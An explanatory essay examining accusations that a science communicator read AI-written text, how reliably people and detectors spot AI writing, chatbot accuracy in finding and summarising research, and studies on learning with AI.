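Shultz leaves out the possibility that Green would have used the phrase without AI. People thanked one another for pushback before ChatGPT existed, and language models learned such polite phrases from human writing. Plagiarism Today makes a similar point about parentheses. Some readers treat them as a sign of AI, but its writer has overused them for thirty years.

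### The lawmaker who read out a chatbot's reply

Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative member of New Brunswick's legislature, was the Canadian lawmaker whose slip made people quicker to suspect Green. In a speech there, he warned that citizens often expect advocacy offices to do more than they have the power to do. Then he said, "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section", and explained that it would read like a legislative speech. Beschizza (2026) quotes the passage in *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all*.

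Israel National News' *Canadian politician reads AI prompts during legislative speech* (2026) counts three such slips, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1607* lists two. The database dates the speech to 9 June, about seven weeks before Green's episode, though the clip was only days old when viewers accused Green. Oliver has confirmed that he used AI to prepare the speech, according to CBC's *MLA under scrutiny after reading AI-written speech in New Brunswick Legislature* (2026).

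Oliver read out a chatbot's introduction to a passage it had rewritten. Headlines said he had read out AI prompts, but a prompt is what the user types. Nobody addressing a legislature would announce a more natural version of the section he had just delivered, so there is practically no other explanation for Oliver's words. But it is quite normal for a host to thank a guest for an objection, so a script that includes such thanks could have been written by a person.

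Oliver is unlikely to be the only politician who uses a chatbot to write speeches. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) found that undisclosed AI text rose steadily after 2022 in written statements and motions from the British and Swedish parliaments. Most of those who use AI presumably delete the chatbot's remarks to the user before anyone else sees them.

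### How much the phrase proves

Some invented numbers show how the inference works. Suppose 5% of video scripts contain text pasted from a chatbot. Suppose too that the phrase appears in 2% of those scripts and in 0.05% of all the others. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that a script with the phrase contains pasted text:

(0.05 × 0.02) / (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.68

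The phrase raises the chance that a script contains pasted text from 5% to about 68%, because it is 40 times as common in those scripts as in others. A viewer who made these assumptions would have good reason to suspect Green, but suspicions like hers would be wrong about one time in three.

But Green was a heavy chatbot user answering a guest, which may have made him more likely to say the phrase on his own. If someone in that position would do so in 0.4% of scripts, the phrase is only five times as common in scripts with pasted text, and the chance that his script contained pasted text falls to about 21%. The table shows the same calculations as counts for 100,000 scripts, and its last row adds another case.

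| Assumptions (all invented) | Scripts with pasted text and the phrase | Other scripts with the phrase | Chance of pasted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% pasted, others say it in 0.05% | 100 | about 48 | 68% |
| 5% pasted, others say it in 0.4% | 100 | 380 | 21% |
| 20% pasted, others say it in 0.4% | 400 | 320 | 56% |

The first two rows differ only in how often a person would say the phrase without reading it from a chatbot. That difference alone changes the likely explanation from pasted text to an ad-lib, and nobody has measured the real rate for Green or anyone like him. Viewers who felt certain were in effect assuming that the rate was tiny. At 0.4%, he would say the phrase in about one script in 250, and the video that went viral would be the one made from that script.

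The last row allows for the possibility that a heavy user is also more likely to paste. Green's admission that he relied on ChatGPT therefore makes both explanations more plausible, and the result depends on which one it supports more. The exact numbers hardly matter in Oliver's case, because even if one innocent speech in a million contained a sentence like his, the chance of pasted text would be 99.9% using the original 5% and 2%.

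### How well people recognise AI writing

Most of Green's accusers were judging by how the writing sounded, and in experiments most people do this poorly. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether AI had written people's descriptions of themselves. They were right 50–52% of the time, which is about chance. In other work it cites, training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

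Studies of news and similar texts have had similar results. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of text from six families of language models and concluded that people could not tell it from human writing. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognised AI-written content 58.6% of the time when it was fake but only 44.6% when it was true. A careful science communicator's script would be in the true category, where AI writing was harder to recognise.

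Professional experience with a kind of writing makes people slightly better at telling whether AI wrote it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study of 63 university lecturers who read excerpts of academic writing. They recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, so they mistook more than a third of the human texts for AI.

Some people who often use language models for writing do far better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid readers to judge whether AI had written non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Five frequent users judged all 300 articles, half of them by AI, and their majority verdict was wrong only once. In the first batch of 60 articles, these five caught 93% of the AI articles on average and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Four readers who never used the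 models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones. These four were nearly as confident as the frequent users, rating their certainty at 4.03 out of 5, compared with 4.39.

This casts some doubt on the judgement of fans who recognised the phrase but avoid chatbots on principle, since their experience of AI is similar to that of the four readers who did badly without realising it. But a stock phrase is easier to recognise than a whole style, and anyone who has seen a few screenshots of ChatGPT apologising could have learned this one.

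Even the experts' skill would not apply to Green's sentence. They had a whole article in which to look for overused words, formulaic sentences, vaguely optimistic conclusions and a lack of originality. Green's sentence has 29 words, too few to have a structure or a conclusion, and the suspicion rests on one clue.

The experts' near-perfect record also depended on voting. One of them caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, an advanced OpenAI model of the time, and none of those it had reworked to sound more human. Another wrongly flagged 12% of the human articles over the whole study. The vote corrected such errors because the readers judged each article independently. When thousands of viewers agree about a viral clip, most of them have not judged it independently, because they saw the accusation along with the clip.

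AI wrote half the articles in the study, which also makes a reader's suspicions look more reliable than they would be where AI articles are less common. If AI had written only 5% of the articles, as in the first two rows of the table, an expert who caught 93% of those and wrongly flagged 4% of the human-written ones would be right about only about 55% of the articles she flagged.

### What detection software can do

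The best software now judges whole documents much more reliably than a single reader does. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on more than 36,000 documents, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, which makes a leading detector. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model that needed only a simple prompt, each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini one.

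With error rates this low, a flag is strong evidence that AI wrote a script. If 5% of scripts were AI-written and the software wrongly flagged one human script in 10,000, a flagged script would be AI-written more than 99% of the time. Errors may be more common on recent writing. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 new articles that Pangram had judged human, though nobody could verify who wrote them. At that error rate, a flag would be right about 91% of the time, which is still far more reliable than the phrase alone.

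But the documents in these tests averaged 751 words. Suvanto and colleagues note that detectors make more mistakes on short texts, and they removed all texts under 2,000 characters from their Swedish material. Green's sentence has about 155 characters. In earlier work on fiction, members of the same team found that their detector usually relied on many small features. One telltale phrase therefore adds little to the result, and deleting it would not stop the detector from flagging an AI-written text.

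AI writing is even harder to detect in speech. Suvanto and colleagues trained their detector on written texts because transcripts can mix an AI-written manuscript with traces of spontaneous talk. The July episode was mostly conversation, so it has the same problem. If Green added four words of his own to a script, or read four of ChatGPT's in the middle of his own sentence, software couldn't distinguish them from the surrounding words.

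Somebody could still use the software to test whether AI has written any of Green's scripts. His scripted monologues are long enough to test, and the hundreds he made before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would show how often a detector mistakes his natural style for AI. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost Desai and colleagues about $27 per thousand documents, so a viewer could afford it. A run of flagged scripts from 2026 would badly damage his claim that no language model wrote any of them. A clean result would support the claim but wouldn't show where the four words came from.

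A clean result would also be weak evidence that Green hadn't used AI-generated notes, because a script he wrote from them would be in his own prose. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge who had supplied a text's ideas as well as who had worded it. When people had written stories in their own words from an AI's ideas, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas 98% of the time, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30% of the time. It is far from clear that even the better model could do this for a video about red dwarfs, because the facts about a star are the same whoever looks them up, whereas an AI's invented plot may have a recognisable shape.

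### Chatbot language in human speech

Daphne Ippolito, the Carnegie Mellon researcher, told Scientific American that heavy users of AI come to talk like it even when they mean what they say. If so, Green could be telling the truth and his critics could still be right about where the phrase came from. Ippolito calls the wider effect the "homogenization of language".

Ippolito was describing what she had seen in academia, but other researchers had already looked for the effect in recordings. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* that words typical of AI, such as "significant", had become more frequent in talks at machine learning conferences. But speakers often prepare such talks in writing, so the words could have come straight from a chatbot's draft.

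Anderson and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using unscripted podcasts about science and technology. They compared about 11 million words from before 2022 with 11 million from after it, from 17 shows, including Radiolab and Ologies, which explain science to the public much as Green does. Of 20 words that chatbots favour, 14 became more common, five of them significantly. The other six became rarer, two of them significantly. Overall, use of the 20 words rose moderately, while use of a comparison group of synonyms barely changed.

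Not every word became clearly more common. "Delve", the most notorious AI word, didn't rise significantly, and "realm" fell. "Surpass" more than doubled, but only to 3.5 uses per million words. Some of the words were already spreading before ChatGPT, and "align" may have risen because people were talking about aligning AI with human values. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether chatbots caused the change.

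A much larger study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), makes a stronger case that they did. Its expanded version covers 737,083 hours of podcasts, up to April 2026, and uses software to exclude speech that sounded scripted. It compares each word that ChatGPT favours with a set of words that ChatGPT doesn't favour but whose use had followed a similar course before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its comparison between 13 and 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly.

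"Delve" later fell to 15% below its comparison in those podcasts. The decline began around mid-2024, when people were learning to associate the word with AI and OpenAI's later models also used it less. Some speakers evidently avoid a word once they know it makes them sound like a chatbot. Green, a public critic of AI-generated material, would have had good reason to avoid "I appreciate the pushback" if he had noticed himself picking it up.

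He might well not have noticed. Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. If people can pick up a word within twelve rounds of a game, talking a little like ChatGPT is weaker evidence of dependence on it than Shultz supposed.

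These results make it plausible that Green learned the phrase from ChatGPT and believed he had improvised it, but they don't show that he did. The experiment tested single words over a few minutes, with native English speakers recruited online, and the effect was about as strong as the one people have on each other in conversation. The podcast studies also tracked words, so neither they nor the experiment can show whether people now thank others for pushback more often than before.

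The measured changes are also smaller than the eightfold increase in the probability example, from 0.05% to 0.4%, part of which accounted for Green answering a guest. If chatbots had made the phrase just 44% more common in ordinary scripts, as they did with "delve", the chance of pasted text would fall only from 68% to about 59%. But podcast averages include many people who rarely use chatbots, and a heavy user's wording could have changed much more.

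### Records that could settle the Green case

The New Brunswick legislature's official recording of Oliver's speech, which lasted about 34 minutes, proves what he said, and his own admission explains how he came to say it. Green's published video also proves what he said, but he denies the accusation, so finding out how he prepared the passage requires records from before the final edit.

Unedited footage of the cutaway would probably be the most useful evidence. If Green recorded several takes and the phrase appears in only one, he almost certainly improvised it. If it appears at the same point in every take, he was probably reading or repeating something he had prepared. The full conversation with SoupyTime would show whether the guest had raised an objection that Green might want to thank him for.

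The script's editing history could also help, because online word processors usually save earlier versions with the time of each change. If the whole sentence, including the thanks, appeared at once, that would count against Green, especially if a ChatGPT reply contained the same words. A script without the phrase would support him, though he could have read it from separate notes.

Green's ChatGPT conversations from the days before the recording would be the most direct test of the pasted-reply theory. Finding the sentence in one would settle the argument. Not finding it would prove less, since users can delete conversations. Green may not want to publish private chats, but he could let a journalist search them for "pushback" and compare the results with the script and footage.

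Even a complete set of these records might not show whether Green picked up an improvised phrase from ChatGPT or was just being polite. His old videos are a better source, and anyone can search their transcripts. If Green was already thanking people for their pushback in 2015, he didn't learn the phrase from a chatbot.

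## How reliable AI is for finding and summarising science

For most viewers, the origin of four words matters less than whether ChatGPT gave Green accurate information.

A communicator might use a chatbot to find papers, summarise them or answer a question directly. A search can return papers that don't exist or miss important ones. A summary can turn a result from 40 patients into a claim about everyone, and a direct answer can repeat an error from an unreliable web page. No single figure describes how reliable AI is, because error rates vary so much between these tasks and between models released a year apart.

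### References that don't exist

A chatbot is most likely to invent a reference when it can't search the web and has to compose one from what it learned in training.

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI models invent references. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed a reference from each and asked the models to supply it without web search. In 55% of 24,518 responses, the model named a paper that the researchers couldn't find in any of four indexes. The five models released in 2026 did better but still invented 35% of their references and got every detail right in only 32% of responses.

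OpenAI's GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier 76% of the time, but only 48% of its responses were correct in every detail. When models cited a real paper wrongly, they usually got the first author right and made up the other authors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 invented references least often, 10% of the time, largely because it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, about one reference in five was invented. A refusal is more useful to a science communicator than an invented paper, but only two of the 26 models refused often.

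These rates may understate the models' errors, because Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as real if the paper existed, even if it didn't support the passage. More computing effort helps somewhat. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.5 for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers, again without search. More of the references were verifiable at the higher reasoning setting.

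Chatbots invent papers much less often when they can search, which someone researching a video today would normally let them do. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes a test of seven agents in "deep research" mode, where the software searches repeatedly, reads what it finds and writes a report. Five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, invented no citations in five runs each.

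The improvement is recent. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which students asked three chatbots from mid-2025 to find papers for eight research projects. Of 641 references that the researchers checked, 3% cited nonexistent papers and 64% cited real papers but got at least one detail wrong, most often the first author. In July 2026 the researchers repeated one project with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, and all 40 references they checked were correct. One project is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the test of deep-research agents.

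AI systems also sometimes cite links that don't work. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten search and deep-research systems from 2024 and 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in the final answers fell to under 1%.

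Some tests still find that AI tools invent citations. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* reports that more than 80% of ChatGPT's citations were invented, while OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, invented none. The researchers used only two prompts, three times each, and warn that their data were inconsistent. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a study of heart research, ChatGPT-5 was the best of five tools but invented citations when asked for long lists. Communicators would therefore be wise to request only as many papers as they need.

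Even someone who follows citations by hand, as Green did before chatbots, can now run into fabricated references that a paper's own authors failed to catch. An earlier audit by Topaz's team covered 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to *Hallucination Detector* (2026), the share with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. In one surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

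### Papers that a search misses

A list of real papers can still leave out the most important ones. The researchers asked the seven deep-research agents to find studies of how calcium binds to troponin C, a protein in heart muscle. Experts had already identified 19 such studies, all from before 2005. The best agent found about half of them, and GPT-5.5 found 39%. Limited access may be part of the reason, since 37% of the real papers the agents cited were not freely accessible.

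ChatGPT-5 did better in the heart research study, where three specialists rated the results without knowing which tool had found them. They judged that 90% of the papers it found were relevant. It outperformed PubMed, the standard medical database, but missed 40% of the papers the specialists considered essential.

People miss papers too, and in the physics study the experts and ChatGPT's mid-2025 Deep Research mode each found useful work that the other had missed. The experts chose 194 papers for the eight projects and ChatGPT listed 157, but only 18 were on both lists. The experts judged 119 of ChatGPT's remaining papers relevant and 20 irrelevant. Hell and colleagues counted a paper as shared only if the experts and ChatGPT had also put it in the same category, such as "recent" or "highly cited", so the true overlap was probably somewhat larger.

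*Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) criticises the usual method of scoring AI searches against scientists' own reference lists, because scientists also cite papers for reasons other than their topic, such as to credit software. A deep-research system that followed references from paper to paper found about ten times as much of the cited literature as a simple keyword search. A communicator who would otherwise type two words into a database may therefore miss more papers without ChatGPT.

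It makes sense to use a chatbot and also have a person follow citations. Suppose each method finds 60% of the essential papers. If they miss papers independently, both will miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. In practice, they will often miss the same obscure paper, so the gain would be smaller.

### Findings stated too broadly

A summary can be wrong because it states a conclusion too broadly, even if it contains no invented facts. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original abstracts and articles, from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. They checked whether a statement about a particular group had become one about a whole category, as when "most patients in the trial improved" turns into "the treatment helps patients". They also checked whether past-tense results had been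 put in the present tense and whether findings had been turned into recommendations.

Three of the ten models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, broadened conclusions in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models did this least often. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the AI summaries with ones experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. Odds are different from percentages, so if 20% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, about 55% of the AI summaries would have. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure.

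Broad conclusions aren't always mistaken, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified them. Of the 200 original abstracts, 54% already contained one. A summary that goes further than its source is still a problem for communicators, because they can't tell from the summary that the scientists were more careful.

Peters and Chin-Yee ran their latest tests in March 2025, so their rates describe older models. Evidence on later models is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on papers about microbes that cause cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no invented or distorted statements in 75 answers, though they left information out. But *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 preferred sweeping statements in scientific reporting, while the people surveyed disliked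 them. The models studied also rated such statements more highly than laypeople or experts did.

Omissions in AI summaries may now be a more serious problem than false statements. If a summary correctly describes a drug's effect but leaves out that the drug was tested in mice, a communicator could check every sentence and still mislead viewers.

### Answers to direct questions

People who ask a chatbot a question directly leave it to select, summarise and word the information. The best-known test of such answers concerns news. It is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

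The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included citing a page that didn't support the claim. Another measure, accuracy, showed significant problems in 20%. Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 36% for ChatGPT. The broadcasters have a stake in the results because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, but they published their method and many examples.

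The rate of significant problems varied widely between science questions. Excluding sourcing problems, it was 38% for answers to "Is climate change getting better?" and 16% for answers explaining why NASA astronauts were stuck in space. The climate question is vague and invites a judgement, while the astronaut question has a fairly settled answer.

The assistants gave these answers in May and June 2025, when they were already improving. In the BBC's part of the research, the share with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% since an earlier round. By August 2026, chatbots were doing well on a different test, described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026). The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sites, asked them about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely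 than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse, which matters for communicators who think they are avoiding AI by using a search engine.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some gave old information as current, and others described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Chatbots could make similar mistakes with science, such as relying on a study that a newer one has overturned, or applying a result for one species of shrimp to all shrimp.

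### Kurzgesagt's brown dwarfs

Kurzgesagt, an animated science channel with almost 70 full-time staff, tried using AI for the kind of research Green was doing. Its 2025 video *AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel* describes the results through a made-up project about brown dwarfs, which are too small to shine as ordinary stars do. The story combines real projects from several months, so its figures are impressions rather than measurements.

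Kurzgesagt's team used paid accounts and deep-research tools, and the results looked wonderful at first. More than 80% of the information was fairly solid and traceable to papers, Wikipedia or proper articles. The team couldn't find a source for the rest, which included striking details about storms on brown dwarfs. Outside experts also asked where those details had come from. Kurzgesagt concluded that the AI had invented or extrapolated them.

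Some of the traceable sources were also doubtful. One was a news article published under a human's name that read like lightly edited AI text and cited no sources. A detection tool gave it a 72% match, which is weak evidence that AI wrote it. But an article without sources is a poor basis for a science video, whoever wrote it.

A few weeks later, the team came across another channel's video on brown dwarfs that contained all the details they had rejected. It had hundreds of thousands of views, and they feared that the next chatbot to research the subject would find its transcript and treat it as confirmation. Nobody has shown that the other channel used AI, and it might have copied the errors from a web page. Either way, a communicator who looked for a second source would now find a video that repeats the errors.

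Kurzgesagt caught the errors because two or three people check each script in depth, and up to three experts then comment on it. Checking facts and compiling sources takes about 100 hours per video. The channel had a commercial reason to stress this, as the same video advertised its calendar as human-made. But Kurzgesagt said it still used AI as a faster alternative to Google.

### The knitting episode and human error

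The errors in SciShow's 2025 episode "Physicists Don't Understand Why Knitting Works" apparently came from people. Plagiarism Today reports that Green denies AI wrote the episode. Knitters complained that it labelled reverse stockinette, the back of the most common knitted fabric, as "stockinette" and called yarn "string". According to The Daily Dot's *A tremendous disservice*, a producer named Jess admitted that some terms and visuals were wrong and said the production team's knitters had missed them. Jess added that a mislabelled picture didn't make the science untrustworthy.

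Jess was right about the picture, but many viewers were angrier about the framing. They felt the episode treated knitting as something physicists had to explain before it could count as technical, and some saw contempt for a craft associated with women. A fact-checker going through the script claim by claim might not have noticed this problem, but a knitter with a say in what the episode argued might have.

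Green responded on TikTok on 16 September, more than a week after the complaints began. He said he no longer ran SciShow day to day and hadn't wanted to overrule the team. The Daily Dot's *I hope this makes sense* quotes him calling knitting a "tremendous, bonkers technology" and admitting that the wrong framing had affected how he talked about it. The caption began, "I'm sorry to the knitting folks!"

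One bad episode can't show whether people make more mistakes than chatbots. Peters and Chin-Yee measured chatbots against medical experts writing for doctors, which is a demanding standard for a YouTube channel. They also cite research in which scientists and science reporters frequently exaggerated findings. For a fair test, somebody would have to give human researchers and chatbots the same topics and deadlines, then have specialists mark the scripts without knowing which came from chatbots.

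### How much checking helps

Suppose a script makes 20 factual claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one error is about 33%. If a fact-checker catches nine in ten errors, the chance that each claim is wrong falls to 0.2%, and the chance of at least one error falls to 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 4%. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

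| Chance that each claim is wrong | At least one error, unchecked | At least one error, checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 2% |
| 2% | 33% | 4% |
| 4% | 56% | 8% |
| 10% | 88% | 18% |

A checked script with an original error rate of 4% is much safer than an unchecked one with a rate of 2%. On these assumptions, a communicator who doubles her error rate by switching from careful human research to a chatbot's notes can more than make up for it by checking. But if she uses the chatbot to save time and also skips the checking, she starts with more errors and doesn't catch them.

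None of these error rates comes from a study. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, equally likely in every claim and equally easy to catch, and that checking introduces no new ones. But real errors cluster. If five claims come from one bad article, all five may be wrong, which would concentrate the errors in fewer scripts.

A second chatbot can do some of the checking. In the test on microbes and cancer, two smaller models sometimes misread papers but never made the same error, so each might have caught the other's mistakes. Both tended to leave out the same information, though, so a second chatbot is poor at catching omissions. Some errors, such as the wrong volumes in Green's star graphic, can be caught with arithmetic alone.

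### Never using AI as a source

Green's rule that a language model's output is never a source works best against inventions, and would have removed Kurzgesagt's untraceable details about storms.

Checking an AI summary against its source catches overstated findings only if the communicator reads the paper. Confirming that the paper exists won't help, because a summary can overstate a real paper. She has to compare the claim with what the researchers did, including whom or what they studied and how firmly they stated the result. The abstract alone may not be enough, since many abstracts also contain broad conclusions. If the paper is behind a paywall, she can ask its authors for a copy or leave the claim out.

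Taken literally, Green's rule would let him cite an article that someone else produced with AI, like the one Kurzgesagt suspected. His separate promise to link to primary sources largely prevents this, provided he follows each claim back to the original study. He still needs a second search or a specialist to find papers that the chatbot never mentioned.

A communicator who reads only summaries has none of these protections. Her facts may well be right, especially if she uses a current model, but she won't know which limits the summary left out. Summaries may be enough for choosing which of fifty new papers to read, but they aren't enough for telling viewers what a study found.

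Green says he read the papers that ChatGPT found for him. If he read them carefully, he could have caught most of the errors that AI summaries introduce. His AI-generated notes are a greater concern, because errors in them could have reached his scripts unless he traced each claim back to a paper.

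## Whether researching with AI makes a communicator's understanding narrower

In the apology that Rogelberg quotes, Green complained that ChatGPT hadn't given him "the freedom to find all of my own ways into and around a topic". A script could pass every fact-check and still have this fault. Someone who searches for studies of mantis shrimp vision herself may come across a paper on how hard the animals punch, and realise that it would make a better video. If a chatbot answers her question about vision, she may never find that paper.

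Researchers can test Green's complaint as two claims: that people who learn from AI summaries understand a subject less well, and that people who use the same tools end up with the same ideas.

### Learning from summaries or from links

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, tested how well people learn from AI summaries in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of them, people used either a chatbot or an ordinary Google search, for as long as they liked, to learn about an everyday topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden. They then wrote advice for a friend.

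The chatbot users felt they had learned less and put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, more generic and less factual. Readers, who did not know how the writers had done their research, found the chatbot users' advice less helpful and were less likely to follow it, according to Melumad in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*.

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two experiments. In one, researchers tested whether the chatbot had simply given people less information. They let 1,979 people enter only one query and gave them all the same information, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The other experiment compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview. The people who worked from links still wrote richer advice, so the difference apparently comes from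 the work of opening pages, comparing them and deciding what matters.

Adding sources to the summary didn't solve the problem. Melumad and Yun gave some participants a version of GPT that supplied live web links with its answers, but people who had already read a summary had little motivation to open the links.

Participants in these experiments learned about a subject and then explained it to someone else, which is close to what a science communicator does. That makes the experiments unusually relevant to Green. But Hedrih points out that participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice. They also had no audience to lose. The advice is an imperfect measure of what they knew, because a bored participant who understood gardening well could still have written short, dull advice about it.

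### What people remember

Experiments that test memory directly are mostly consistent with Melumad and Yun's findings. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave computer science students three programming tasks to complete with either ChatGPT or a web search without AI. They analysed results from 55 students.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
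| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code that students called their own | 45% | 81% |

The ChatGPT users did much better work but remembered less about it. Both groups forgot very little over the two days, so the ChatGPT users had probably learned less to begin with.

The gap can last longer than that. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did worse on a test 45 days later than those who had studied traditionally. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could do for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained.

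Communicators can look up facts they forget, so using knowledge matters more to them than recalling it. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) describes a small experiment in which one question tested the use of knowledge by asking people to interpret a nutrition label. After learning with ChatGPT, 57% answered correctly, a significantly smaller share than in the group that used Google. The two groups had not differed significantly on the same question beforehand.

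### The essay-writing study

The best-known research on this subject is also among the weakest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people from universities around Boston to write short essays on questions such as whether a perfect society is possible. One group of 18 could use only ChatGPT, another could search the web without AI, and the third had no help. Each participant had 20 minutes per essay and wore an electrode cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity.

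The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly activity in different parts of the brain is linked. Right after handing in their first essay, none of them could correctly quote a sentence from it, but 15 of the 18 web searchers and 16 of the 18 unaided writers could.

Kosmyna told Scientific American, in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that the study did not show that chatbots damage the brain, though many people took it as proof that they do. She also said that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. It can mean that someone is concentrating, thinking inefficiently or feeling overwhelmed.

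In *Comment on*, a critique of the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that the study needed about 159 participants to reliably detect medium-sized effects. They also found contradictions in how the study reported its results and doubted that quoting a sentence shows understanding. Kosmyna and colleagues had asked participants to summarise their own arguments, which would have been a better test, but didn't report how well the participants did.

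The difference in quoting is too large to be chance, even with 18 people per group. The explanation is that by the third essay, the ChatGPT users were mostly copying and pasting, and people don't memorise text they have pasted. The difference therefore has little bearing on a communicator who writes her own script. The results for web searchers are more relevant to Green. They could quote their essays about as well as the people who had no help, which suggests that looking things up doesn't harm memory if people still do the writing.

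In a fourth session, 18 of the participants swapped methods. Former ChatGPT users who now wrote unaided showed weaker connectivity than the unaided writers had shown in their later essays. The researchers saw this as a possible lasting effect of using the chatbot. An article on PsyPost offers a simpler explanation: the unaided writers had practised three times, while the former ChatGPT users were writing without help for the first time. A fair comparison would have given them three unaided sessions too.

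### When AI helps people learn

Plenty of research has found that AI improves learning. *The calculator analogy* summarises four meta-analyses from 2025, all of which linked language models to better achievement and knowledge. The improvements were generally moderate to large.

*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 trials of personalised learning aids that use language models. Students with these aids scored about half a standard deviation higher on theoretical knowledge, which would put the average user ahead of roughly 70% of students without one. But the results varied so much between trials that the reviewers had very low certainty in the pooled result. They estimated that a new trial could show anything from substantial harm to a very large benefit.

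These results may differ from the others because the AI did different things. Melumad and Yun's participants got the answer at once, whereas a learning aid can ask a student questions and correct her answers. Guido Makransky, an educational psychologist at the University of Copenhagen, told Scientific American that chatbots work best as tutors when they prompt students to reflect instead of handing them answers.

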